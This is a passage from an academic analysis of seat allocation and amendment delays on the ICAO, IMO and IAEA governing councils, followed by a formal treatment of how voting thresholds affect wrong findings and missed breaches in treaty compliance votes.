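This arrangement separates the question of whether a state is important enough for a seat from the question of whether other states want it to have one. ICAO's elections combine the two. A government that thinks it belongs among the ten can argue its case on industrial grounds before a committee whose task is to examine them. At ICAO, Russia could have proved that it was one of the eleven most important aviation states and still have lost. The ILO's procedure is still political, since the Governing Body and the Conference both decide by vote. The main difficulty also remains, because "chief industrial importance" needs a measure just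 as "most advanced" does.

### Changing the number of seats

All three organisations have adopted treaty amendments to change these arrangements. After the plenary adopts an amendment, a large share of the members must ratify or accept it, usually through their domestic procedures. This step takes longer than adoption, and at ICAO it has taken two to twelve years.

| ICAO Council enlarged to | Adopted | In force | Delay |
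| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seats | March 1971 | January 1973 | Under 2 years |
| 33 seats | October 1974 | February 1980 | Over 5 years |
| 36 seats | October 1990 | November 2002 | 12 years |
| 40 seats | 2016 | June 2026 | Almost 10 years |

The Assembly required 128 ratifications for the latest enlargement of the ICAO Council, from 36 to 40 members, according to the UK government's *Protocol Amendment Article 50(a) Convention International Civil Aviation* (2022). The amendment was still nine short when the Assembly met in autumn 2025. Ecuador provided the last ratification, according to CAPA's *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states* (2026), and the change took effect on 12 June 2026.

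The Council recommended filling all four new seats in Part Three for the rest of the term and left open how the Assembly should divide the 40 seats in 2028. On 20 November 2026 an extraordinary session elected Ethiopia and Türkiye with 133 votes each, Oman with 125 and Indonesia with 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*. Sonsöz's *Dışişleri Bakanlığı duyurdu* (2026) reported that Türkiye was the European aviation group's only candidate, so some of the selection took place before the vote. Russia did not stand. Ukraine's ministry attributed this to pressure from Ukraine and its partners, though Russia's three defeats the year before would also explain it.

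Before 2022, states of chief importance held eleven of 36 seats, or 31 per cent. With four more geographic seats, they hold ten of 40, or 25 per cent. The decline comes partly from the enlargement and partly from the seat that Russia could not win.

The shipping amendment is much further from taking effect. IMO's *Resolution A.1152(32)* (2021) would enlarge the Council to 52 members, with twelve each in categories (a) and (b) and 28 in category (c), and double the term to four years. The amendment takes effect twelve months after two-thirds of the members accept it, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. That required 117 acceptances when the IMO had 175 members, according to Cyprus Shipping News' *Canada accepts amendments to expand IMO Council* (2023), and requires 118 now that it has 176. ICAO's requirement stayed at 128 regardless of how many states joined after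 2016.

Only 35 states had accepted the amendment by June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*. The IMO Assembly had urged members to bring it into force by 2025, but acceptances slowed after 2023. Seven states accepted in 2022, sixteen in 2023, eight in 2024, four in 2025 and none in the first months of 2026.

The amendment is stuck because some 130 states outside category (a) have not accepted it, including many that would have a better chance of a seat on a larger council. Of the ten leading shipping states in category (a), only Greece and Norway have accepted it, compared with nine of the ten members in category (b). But if the other eight accepted, the total would still be only 43, so any wish to protect their position would not explain the delay. The 2021 resolution records "general agreement" among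 members, so the most likely cause is that few governments treat the amendment as urgent.

Russia, one of the 35, accepted in July 2024, some months after losing its seat. If category (a) had had twelve places in 2025 and the candidates had been the same, its eleventh place would have ranked high enough for a seat.

An amendment to the ILO Constitution adopted in 1986 would abolish the ten industrial seats, but three decades later it was still not in force. Under Article 36, an amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including at least five of the ten states of chief industrial importance. Six of those ten can therefore preserve the reserved seats by not ratifying, even if every other member ratifies. Leading states at ICAO and the IMO have no such protection, because their ratifications count the same as any other member's.

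## Regional seats and the unratified enlargement of the IAEA Board

IAEA members approved a larger Board of Governors in 1999, but the enlargement is still not in force and needs more acceptances today than it did in 2007. The delay matters most to states that depend on the Board's 22 elected seats, because the Statute still divides those seats among regions as members agreed in 1970. The Agency had 103 members when that division took effect and has 182 now. Twelve current members belong to no region and so cannot be elected.

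### How the areas share the Board

The eight areas the Board uses to designate members also apply to the elected seats. The table combines the division of elected seats, as Mayhew sets it out, with the usual distribution of designated seats.

| Area | Designated | Elected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western Europe | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Latin America | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Africa | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 3 | 4 |
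| Middle East and South Asia | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Far East | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| North America | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Floating seats | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Three areas share one floating seat: the Middle East and South Asia; South East Asia and the Pacific; and the Far East. Africa shares the other floating seat with the first two of these areas.

Western Europe has the most seats on the IAEA Board because its designated seats are additional to its regional quota. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the Executive Council seats reserved for states with large chemical industries count towards each region's quota. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which has never entered into force, has a similar plan for its own council and uses monitoring capability as one of the criteria. Under both treaties, a state's technical standing helps it compete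 for a seat within its region but does not give the region another seat. Drafters can still favour an industrial region, but they have to do so openly and only once, when they set the quotas.

The General Conference fills half of the IAEA Board's elected seats each September. In 2026 it chose Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026). In practice, each area group works out beforehand whose turn it is, and if the group agrees on its candidates, the Conference has little left to decide. But some seats are contested. Ukraine stood in 2018 and lost, then won in 2023 with 79 votes, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins IAEA Board of Governors*.

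States in larger groups wait longer for a seat if the number of seats is the same. If n states take equal turns in s seats, each begins a two-year term every 2n/s years. Actual waits vary because groups do not have to rotate equally. Romania returned to the Board in 2025 for the first time since 2010 (Romania Insider, *Romania elected to IAEA Board of Governors for first time since 2010*, 2025).

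### The arithmetic of 1977

In 1977 Africa had 25 of the Agency's 109 members, or 23 per cent, but only 15 per cent of the seats on the Board. The Middle East and South Asia had 16 members, or 15 per cent, and 10 per cent of the seats. In proportion to membership, Africa would have had about eight of the 34 seats and the Middle East and South Asia five. Leaving aside the floating seats, Africa had five and the Middle East and South Asia three. Together they were five seats short, the same number that Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for that year.

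The five sponsors wanted to add these seats without taking any from other areas. The Board would have grown to 39, so Africa's eight seats would still have been only 21 per cent of the total.

Pakistan also put the average interval between turns at over nine years in these two areas and under six years in the others. The formula above gives a similar result for the two areas. Excluding their two designated members, they had 39 states for eight elected seats, including both floating seats, so each state would get a turn about every ten years.

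The United States replied that technology and financial support should count alongside geography. Bangladesh's delegate said the Americans had discovered "a new definition of equitable geographical distribution". The complaint was reasonable, because technology already counted towards the designated seats, and counting it again for the elected seats would have favoured the same states twice. Niger added that the two areas included the main uranium producers, so they had a claim even by the Agency's own technical criteria.

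Other objections concerned size. The United Kingdom doubted that a larger Board would be efficient. When Spain and Italy proposed 44 seats in the mid-1980s, the United States circulated a paper warning that enlargement would make it harder for the chair to consult everyone and for members to reach consensus, and would lead to more bargaining between political blocs. Italy and four other European states answered that a larger Board would be more transparent and would bring in more medium-sized states without nuclear weapons. The American concern about consensus has some merit, since each additional member could object. But the OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members and the IMO Council 40, so a Board of 44 should have been manageable.

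Meanwhile, the proportion of members with a seat was falling. In 1983, Egypt presented the figures in the first three rows of this table. The 2026 membership figure comes from allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026), which reported that Timor-Leste had become the 182nd member.

| Year | Members | Board seats | Share of members on the Board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 60 | 23 | 38% |
| 1963 | 75 | 25 | 33% |
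| 1973 | 103 | 34 | 33% |
| 2026 | 182 | 35 | 19% |
| 2026, if the 1999 amendment were in force | 182 | 43 | 24% |

To seat a third of its members again, the Agency would need a Board of about 60.

### Two enlargements that took effect

The first enlargement addressed the failure of an informal bargain. Under the original Statute, Africa and the Middle East formed a single area with few members and one elected seat. At the 1956 conference on the Statute, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed an amendment to add a second seat, but it failed. According to South Africa, the vote was tied. Some governments believed they had a "gentleman's agreement" that the area would get one of the three floating seats anyway, but others did not consider themselves bound by it. In 1957 the General Conference elected Egypt to the area's own seat but did not elect Morocco, the area's candidate for a floating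 seat.

In 1961 the Conference approved two more elected seats by acclamation and guaranteed the area three seats in total. At the same session, it again failed to elect an African state, which India's delegate called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which a few members described as "second-class membership". African states had learned that a regional understanding had little effect on an election unless it was written into the treaty.

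The second enlargement, approved in 1970, made Africa a separate area and combined the Middle East with South Asia. Many newly independent states had joined the Agency since 1957, but the Board could not agree on how to make room for them. It sent five proposals to the General Conference without recommending any, and the Conference chose one by vote, despite opposition from the Soviet bloc.

After 1977, members instead looked for a formula that nobody would oppose. Senegal said in 1978 that those who now insisted on unanimity should remember how the 1970 amendment had passed, but few members seem to have heeded this. In 1997 the chairman of the Board still assumed that any solution required consensus, so in practice each area could block a change that helped another.

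| Board seats | Approved | In force | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 to 25 | 1961 | February 1963 | Under 18 months |
| 25 to 34 | 1970 | June 1973 | Under 3 years |
| 34 to 35 (for China) | 1984 | 1989 or 1990 | 5 to 6 years |
| 35 to 43 | October 1999 | Not in force | 27 years so far |

Mayhew gives 1990 as the date of entry into force for China's seat, while a leaflet from the IAEA's legal office gives 1989.

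### States without an area

The Statute names the areas but does not list the states in each, and the secretariat does not assign members to them. A group can refuse any applicant, and it can accept a state from outside its region. A member that no group accepts is called an arealess state.

In 2023 Kazakhstan asked the chairs of the eight groups for their membership lists and found that 17 IAEA members were on none of them. The IAEA's *Communication datée du 8 août 2023 reçue de la mission permanente* (2023) lists the 17 as Israel, Bahrain, Nepal, Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, the five Central Asian republics and six Pacific island states. These states cannot win a Board seat, nominate candidates for leading positions in the General Conference or take part in regional consultations, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA*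 (2025).

A group's existing members have a practical reason to keep it small. By the formula above, each new member adds 2/s years to everyone's wait, which is half a year in a group with four elected seats and two years in a group with one. South East Asia and the Pacific, the natural group for most of the island states, has only one seat of its own.

The dispute over Israel has a different cause, which is that Arab members did not want Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a comprehensive peace in the region. In 1996 the president of the General Conference read out an agreed statement that sovereign equality required every member to belong to an area. Iran and Pakistan objected that this was in substance an Israeli draft resolution from the year before, which the Conference had never adopted. Morocco's ambassador defended the statement but compared Israel's position with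 that of South Africa, which the African group had excluded under apartheid and welcomed back afterwards. On this view, membership of a group depends on a state's relations with its neighbours. That may suit a diplomatic caucus, but this one also controls access to the Board, which judges compliance.

The CTBT avoids the problem by listing every state under a region in an annex, so a state's eligibility for the treaty's Executive Council would not depend on its neighbours' consent. But the treaty is not in force, so nobody knows how well a regional group would work with a member that others in the group refuse to deal with.

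### Kazakhstan's way in

Kazakhstan joined the IAEA in 1994, and the IAEA's *Country Factsheets* list no term on the Board. It began trying to join the Far East group in 2009. By June 2025 it had written support from China, Japan, Mongolia and Vietnam, according to a Kazakh paper in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2025). In the paper, Kazakhstan accused South Korea of failing to carry out a written promise of support. The promise was made on the condition that Kazakhstan's accession "does not affect its status in the IAEA Board of Governors".

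South Korea's concern is understandable. China and Japan hold designated seats, so the group's other members share its one elected seat. Before Cambodia and Kazakhstan joined, there were four such members, and each could expect the seat every eight years under equal rotation. Now that six states share it, the interval is twelve years, unless the group also wins a floating seat.

Kazakhstan first sought support from the whole membership. In September 2023 the General Conference adopted a resolution on sovereign equality by 99 votes to 2, with 16 abstentions. Its 56 co-sponsors included all EU states, the United States, the United Kingdom and China, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023). But the resolution could only encourage the groups "to exercise appropriate flexibility" and endorse a "Group of Friends" to work on the problem.

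This group later suggested placements for all 17 states, with Israel in Western Europe and Kazakhstan in Eastern Europe. In another paper, it proposed that an area group that did not answer an application should give up one nomination, one time only, so that a state with no area group could have the seat. Neither idea gained much support.

Just before the 2025 General Conference, Kazakhstan announced that it would stand for a Far East seat anyway, against the Philippines, whose turn it apparently was. The Statute reserves the seat for a representative of "the area of the Far East", and it was not obvious that a state needed the group's permission to qualify. After negotiations on the floor of the Conference, members agreed that Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would join the group if nobody objected before the Board met in November. The IAEA (2025) listed the Philippines among the states elected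 that week, so the Conference never had to decide whether permission was needed. Kazakhstan's admission became official on 21 November.

Sixteen years of requests had been less effective than one credible threat to disrupt an election. Other states not assigned to an area would find this tactic hard to copy, because Kazakhstan had already won over most of the group and spent several years building support in the General Conference.

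The number of states without an area group has since fallen to twelve. The Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan’s Efforts* names Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Nepal as the five states that have joined groups since 2023. Kyrgyzstan is not among them, despite the deal.

### The terms of the 1999 amendment

The 1999 amendment would enlarge the Board and solve the problem of states that belong to no regional area. Combining the two changes made agreement possible but made the amendment much harder to bring into force.

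Japan proposed the basic text in 1998. Kuwait, writing for the Arab members, called it a good basis for negotiations but wanted each area to decide which states could join. Kuwait added that the Arab states could accept any solution that did not put Israel in their area before a peace settlement. Slovenia, which then chaired the Board, found a way forward in June 1999 by modifying the paragraph on allocating members to areas.

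The amendment would raise the number of designated seats from 13 to 18 and elected seats from 22 to 25. Two conditions must be met before it takes effect:

1. Two-thirds of all IAEA members must accept it.
2. The Board must adopt a list that places every member in one of the eight areas, and the General Conference must confirm it, in each case by 90 per cent of those present and voting.

Slovenia's change raised the majority required in the General Conference from two-thirds to 90 per cent. If all members vote, four of the 35 Board members can defeat the list, as can 19 of the 182 members of the General Conference, which is fewer states than Africa had in 1977. The second condition therefore gives any sizeable regional bloc a veto over the region to which Israel is assigned.

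General support for sovereign equality does not show that a list assigning states to areas could pass. The 2023 resolution received 98 per cent of the yes and no votes, but it made no such assignments. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some said the subject was too sensitive for one, and others said there were several.

Slovenia's text also requires consensus "within any area affected by the change" before members can alter the list. This protects the Arab states after the list has passed, but it may block future members from joining an area. If adding a new member counts as a change, a single state could keep the newcomer out of its area, and the Agency would again start to accumulate states without an area.

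### Why the amendment is stuck

In June 2025, 68 states had accepted the amendment and 120 were needed, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, records two more acceptances since then, by Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026. The IAEA now has 182 members, so the required two-thirds is 122 acceptances.

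| | Accepted | Needed | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2007 | 47 | 96 | 49 |
| June 2025 | 68 | 120 | 52 |
| 2026 | 70 | 122 | 52 |

Twenty-three acceptances in nineteen years have not kept up with the growth in membership. Because the threshold is two-thirds of the membership, every three states that join the Agency raise the target by two, and new members have other priorities than ratifying a decision from 1999. Seventy acceptances would have been just enough in 1973, when two-thirds of the membership was 69.

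However, the rising requirement only partly explains the shortfall. If it had stayed at its 2007 level of 96, as ICAO's stayed at 128, the amendment would still be 26 acceptances short. Acceptances had slowed even before 2007, with 41 states accepting in roughly the first five years and only 29 in the two decades since.

Opposition from the leading nuclear states is also a weak explanation for the lack of ratification. The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted the enlargement, and they would gain little from it because they already have designated seats. But Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom also have designated seats, and they had accepted it by early 2001.

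More surprisingly, many of the states that should want the amendment have not accepted it. The acceptances do not follow the long division Mayhew describes between developing countries that pressed for enlargement and developed countries that resisted it. About 40 of the 70 accepting states are European and only 10 are African. Of the five states that asked for more seats in 1977, Libya and Pakistan have accepted, while Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria have not. Nine of the twelve states that belong to no area have not accepted, although the amendment cannot take effect until they have one.

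The amendment's contents may partly explain why it has not been ratified. African and Asian states had campaigned for elected seats, but only three of the eight new seats would be elected. The designated share of the Board would rise from 37 to 42 per cent. A country with no nuclear industry would have a slightly better chance of a seat but might still wait a decade for one, so it has little reason to take the amendment through parliament.

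The second condition gives governments another reason to wait. Every acceptance of the 1961 and 1970 amendments brought the new seats closer, but a government can now ratify and see no result, because members would still have to negotiate the list even after 122 acceptances. Some members have also begun to call the amendment outdated. Iran wants to reconsider the whole structure of the Board, whereas most states not assigned to an area, and their supporters, want to put into effect what members agreed in 1999. The IAEA has tried outreach and legislative assistance, which can help a government that has not got round to ratifying but cannot settle which area Israel belongs to.

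### Keeping the seats up to date

Drafters of a new treaty could avoid some of this by letting the distribution of seats change without an amendment. Spain's 1982 formula would have done so by tying the number of seats to total membership, but the Board would have kept growing. A treaty could instead fix the total and reallocate the elected seats every few years according to each region's membership. In 1977 that would have given Africa five of the 22 elected seats and the Middle East and South Asia three, without enlarging the Board. Other regions would have lost seats, however, and would have been unlikely to agree. Nigeria's 1982 suggestion that members redistribute the existing seats produced no change. States may accept a reallocation rule more readily when they draft the treaty, before anyone knows which regions will grow.

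Automatic reapportionment would also make groups more willing to admit applicants. Under fixed quotas, a newcomer lengthens the queue for seats without adding any. If seats followed membership, each newcomer would strengthen the group's claim to another seat, offsetting at least part of the longer wait. This would probably have helped Kazakhstan and the Pacific islands more than Israel, whose exclusion has little to do with the queue.

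Review dates are a weaker remedy. The Statute only put the question of a general review on the agenda of the General Conference's fifth annual session, and the review itself needed majority approval. The special seats for uranium producers, which critics had wanted members to reconsider, lasted until 1973. From 1977 members discussed elected seats almost every year for two decades, so they had enough occasions to talk. A review would be more useful with a default result. For example, a new division of seats based on current membership could take effect unless the plenary voted for a different one.

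The third possibility is to make amendment easier. The treaty could fix the number of ratifications required on the day the plenary adopts a change, so that new members do not raise it. It could also set a deadline, after which members would have to renegotiate the text or abandon it. Or drafters could put the regional quotas and the list of states in an annex that the plenary can change by a two-thirds vote, without national ratification.

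The IAEA's experience suggests that changes of this last kind are much easier to make. A working group spent most of 1988 on the composition of the Board, and its only concrete result was a decision to open the Board's committees on technical assistance and on the budget to non-members, which the Board could do on its own authority. But a two-thirds majority could use the same power to take seats from a region it dislikes. To limit this risk, the treaty's main text could guarantee each region a minimum number of seats and leave only the rest to the annex.

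## How the threshold affects wrong findings and missed breaches

A council that votes on compliance can wrongly find a breach or miss a real one. If members vote the same way whatever the threshold, requiring more votes to find a breach makes wrong findings rarer and missed breaches more common. The size of this trade-off depends on how well members judge the evidence and how many have already taken sides.

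### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the simplest case in 1785. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, concerns a group that chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer by majority vote. It applies when every member has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than one half, and the members' errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. Among groups of odd size, larger ones are then more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as size increases. If p is 0.7, a group of three reaches the right answer 78 per cent of the time, a group of nine 90 per cent, and a group of 35, the size of the IAEA Board, more than 99 per cent.

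Now suppose a council of nine considers an accusation. Each member judges correctly with probability 0.7, whether or not the breach is real, and votes accordingly. If q is the probability that a member votes yes, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly j yes votes among n members:

P(j) = C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. If the breach is real, q is 0.7. If there is no breach, members vote yes only by mistake, so q is 0.3.

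| Yes votes | C(9, j) | Probability if the breach is real | Probability if there is no breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 126 | 0.1715 | 0.0735 |
| 6 | 84 | 0.2668 | 0.0210 |
| 7 | 36 | 0.2668 | 0.0039 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.1556 | 0.0004 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.0404 | 0.00002 |

The probability of a finding is the sum of the rows from the threshold downwards. If a finding needs five votes, the council finds a real breach with probability 0.901 and wrongly finds a breach when there was none with probability 0.099. With six votes, or two-thirds, the figures are 0.730 and 0.025. Unanimity reduces the probability of a wrong finding to 0.00002, but the council then finds only 4 per cent of real breaches.

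Raising the threshold from five votes to six changes the result only when the vote is 5 to 4 in favour of finding a breach. Such a vote is 7/3 times as likely if the breach is real as if it is not (0.1715 against 0.0735). So if half of all accusations are true, 70 per cent of the findings that the higher threshold blocks would have been correct. If only one accusation in ten is true, about 21 per cent would have been. A treaty under which inspectors bring only well-supported cases can therefore use a lower threshold than one under which any member can accuse another.

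The theorem also assumes that all members judge equally well. If three expert members are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority is right 97 per cent of the time. Adding six members who are each right 60 per cent of the time lowers that figure to 91 per cent. This partly supports the expertise argument for designated seats. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that designers rarely know how competent each member is and that any proxy may mislead them. "Most advanced" in nuclear technology is such a proxy, since a state can be good at building reactors without being an impartial judge of evidence.

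### Allies, rivals and abstainers

States do not always vote on the evidence. Suppose three of the nine members are allies of the accused and always vote no. Only six members now vote on the evidence, so n is 6, but the council still needs as many yes votes as before. If the breach is real, the probability of at least five yes votes is 6 × 0.7^5 × 0.3 + 0.7^6 = 0.420. The probability of six is 0.7^6 = 0.118, and nine votes are impossible.

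If the three are rivals who always vote yes, the council needs only two more yes votes from the six judging members to reach five, and three more to reach six.

| Council of nine | Five votes | Six votes | Nine votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All judge the evidence: real breach found | 0.901 | 0.730 | 0.040 |
| All judge the evidence: wrong finding | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.00002 |
| Three allies: real breach found | 0.420 | 0.118 | 0 |
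| Three allies: wrong finding | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Three rivals: real breach found | 0.989 | 0.930 | 0.118 |
| Three rivals: wrong finding | 0.580 | 0.256 | 0.001 |

With three rivals on the council and a five-vote threshold, an innocent state is more likely than not to be found in breach. A two-thirds rule cuts that risk by more than half, which is probably the best argument for it. But the same rule makes it very hard for the council to find a state with three allies in breach. Drafters therefore have to decide whether blocs of rivals or blocs of allies worry them more, and the voting records of the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies provide some evidence on that question.

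If the three members abstain instead and the council counts all members, the probability of finding a real breach with a five-vote threshold is again 0.420. If only members present and voting count, four yes votes out of six are a majority, and the council finds a real breach with probability 0.744 and a false one with probability 0.070. A present-and-voting rule thus preserves much of the council's accuracy when some members abstain.

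### One inspectors' report for all members

The members of a treaty council mostly rely on the same inspectors' report, so their errors are not independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats shared evidence as a common cause of votes. If the evidence misleads one member, it will probably mislead others too. A secret ballot would not prevent this, because the members could make the same mistake without influencing one another.

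Suppose the report is misleading in one case out of six. Members judge correctly 80 per cent of the time when the report is sound and 20 per cent of the time when it is misleading, so each is still right 70 per cent of the time on average. But a majority of nine is right only 82 per cent of the time, down from 90. Adding members cannot raise the figure above 83 per cent, the share of cases in which the report is sound.

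Raising the threshold from five votes to six also helps less when members rely on a shared report. With independent errors, the change cut wrong findings by about three-quarters. Here it cuts them only from 18 per cent to 15 per cent, because most of the remaining errors come from reports that mislead nearly everyone. A second source of evidence would help more against such reports than a stricter voting rule. For example, two laboratories could analyse the same samples separately, or members could check the report against their own satellite images. Governments can also bring their own intelligence, though the government with the most to share may be the accuser.

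Some disputes also have no clear correct answer. Whether inspectors found undeclared material is a factual question, but whether a state's failure to explain it amounts to noncompliance depends partly on how members read the treaty. The theorem fits referral even less well, because governments may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it is wise to involve the Security Council.

### Strategic voting under unanimity

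The analysis so far assumes that members vote according to their own judgment of the evidence, whatever the threshold. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that this may not be the best way for a jury to reach a correct verdict when conviction requires unanimity. A juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt should therefore consider what evidence would have led the others to vote that way.

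Under unanimity, a no vote from a member of the nine-member council who thinks there was no breach matters only if the other eight vote yes. If those eight vote as they judge, and if half of all accusations are true, then eight judgements that there was a breach and one that there wasn't put the odds of a real breach at (7/3)^7, or about 377 to 1. The member should therefore vote yes despite its own view.

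If every member reasons like this, however, a yes vote no longer says much about the evidence. In equilibrium, members who think there was a breach always vote yes, and those who think there was none vote yes with some probability s. The value of s has to leave these doubters indifferent between voting yes and no. If members consider both errors equally bad, this requires:

[(0.7 + 0.3s) / (0.3 + 0.7s)]^8 = 7/3

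The solution is s ≈ 0.77, so doubters vote yes about three-quarters of the time. The probability of a wrong finding is (0.3 + 0.7s)^9, or about 0.20, and the probability of finding a real breach is (0.7 + 0.3s)^9, or about 0.52. The simple majority rule does better on both, with a 0.099 probability of a wrong finding and a 0.901 probability of finding a real breach.

Under these assumptions, a larger council is more likely to make wrong findings if it requires unanimity, and the probability approaches 0.23 as the council grows. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later paper on the same model, uses the term "Jury Paradox" for the persistence of this error in large groups. The paper notes that requiring more votes may not actually protect the innocent, though it is a natural choice for people who think convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty.

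The problem arises when the threshold does not match the certainty members want before finding a breach. With a six-vote threshold, a member's vote decides the outcome when five others vote yes and three vote no. If that member doubts there was a breach, adding its judgement makes the evidence 5 to 4, which means a 70 per cent chance of a real breach. If it thinks there was a breach, the evidence is 6 to 3 and the chance is 93 per cent. If members want a level of certainty between these two figures, they can all vote as they judge and the rule works as intended. Under unanimity, honest voting makes sense only for members who want more than 99.7 per cent certainty.

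### What happened in the laboratory

Voting strategically is hard because voters have to imagine a rare situation and reason back from it. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people vote this way. Their subjects faced a decision like a jury's, and each had private information pointing towards guilt or innocence. The experimenters varied the size of the group (three or six), the rule for conviction (majority or unanimity) and whether the group could deliberate before voting.

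Individuals behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence. At the group level, however, Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, whereas the theory says that unanimity can produce more.

Both results can be true partly because a modest departure from equilibrium by individual voters has a large effect on the verdict under unanimity. If private information is right 70 per cent of the time, the equilibrium for a group of six has doubters voting to convict 65 per cent of the time, and the group convicts an innocent defendant with probability 0.19. A four-vote majority would do so with probability 0.07. But if doubters vote to convict only half the time, the figure under unanimity falls from 0.19 to 0.08, because the probabilities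 of the six votes are multiplied together. In a group of three, the theory itself predicts fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity, with a probability of 0.14 against 0.22 for a majority.

The same calculation suggests that unanimity would miss many breaches. If doubters in the group of six vote to convict half the time, the group convicts a guilty defendant with probability 0.38. The experiment weakens the claim that unanimity endangers the innocent, but gives no reason to think that unanimity is good at catching the guilty.

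Having members vote one after another, as in a roll call, does not remove the strategic problem, at least in theory. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, a later laboratory study, notes that Dekel and Piccione (2000) reached the same predictions for jurors who vote in sequence. Communication may matter more. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Coughlan added to the model discussion before the vote and the possibility of a mistrial, and argued that jurors could then have good reason to vote honestly. A failed motion in a treaty council resembles a mistrial because it leaves the question open.

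Diplomats are unlikely to reason like strategic jurors. Sponsors usually count votes in advance, so few members have to guess whether their vote will be decisive, and governments must defend a public vote to allies and to voters at home. If a unanimity rule fails in a treaty council, it is more likely because an ally of the accused votes no than because members reason like strategic jurors.

### The cost of reaching a decision

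The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock looked at voting thresholds without assuming that there is a correct answer. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), asks which rule a rational person would choose before knowing who will win the later votes. The answer depends on two costs:

- External costs are the losses a person expects from decisions that others make against his interests. They fall as the number of required votes rises, and reach zero at unanimity because nobody has to accept a loss.
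- Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the number of required votes, and rise very steeply near unanimity.

The best threshold minimises the sum of the two. Below unanimity, if one member demands too much, the group can seek another member's vote instead. Under unanimity it needs everyone's consent, so each member can hold out for a large share of the gains. In a treaty council, the last state whose vote is needed might demand weaker wording, more time for the accused or a favour on an unrelated matter.

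Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority. It would be the obvious choice only if one of the costs changed abruptly at the halfway point, and they see no reason to expect that. They also argue that decisions that can take away established rights need higher thresholds than other decisions. The IAEA, for example, has a higher threshold for suspending a member.

Buchanan and Tullock's argument for unanimity is harder to apply to a compliance council. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they conclude that a rational person would always want unanimity if decision-making costs were almost zero, and *The Costs of Decision-Making* describes these costs as the only rational economic justification for requiring less. But an accused state with a vote has no reason to consent to a finding against itself, however easy the negotiations are. Unanimity would protect members from adverse findings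 but not from one another's breaches. Buchanan and Tullock do say that decision-making costs should include the cost of agreements never reached. On that reading, missed breaches are part of the decision-making costs of unanimity, and can be a very large part.

A more basic difficulty is that their rational chooser does not know which side he will be on. They acknowledge that the analysis has little relevance where people can predict lasting coalitions and one coalition starts with a clear advantage. States negotiating a treaty often know who their allies are and which programmes inspectors will examine most closely, so they are likely to bargain for the threshold that suits them, as the leading nuclear states bargained for seats in the 1950s.

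### Interests and the option to leave

A government may believe that a breach took place and still vote no, because it needs trade with the accused state or fears that a finding will lead to war. Its vote is then a poor guide to the evidence, and p no longer measures how well the government judges. Keeping the finding separate from any penalty may reduce this problem, but not if everyone expects sanctions to follow.

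The models also treat membership as fixed, but states can refuse to join a treaty or leave it, and error rates for a single case don't include these losses. A wrong finding could drive out a state that was complying. Even a correct finding could lead the violator to leave, ending inspections in the country where they matter most. Missed breaches could also cause compliant members to leave if they conclude that the treaty no longer protects them.

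In Buchanan and Tullock's account, whether people choose to act collectively depends on the voting rule. If too few votes are needed, a person fears adverse decisions more than the harm that collective action is meant to prevent. If too many are needed, reaching agreement takes more effort than it is worth. Participation is worthwhile only at thresholds between these limits, which differ from state to state. A government that expects its rivals to dominate the council will want a high threshold, while one that fears a neighbour's secret weapons programme will want a low one. If the ranges two states will accept do not overlap, no threshold will keep both in the treaty, and the drafters have to offer something else, such as a different distribution of seats or better evidence.

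## Findings adopted by vote: the nuclear and chemical weapons records

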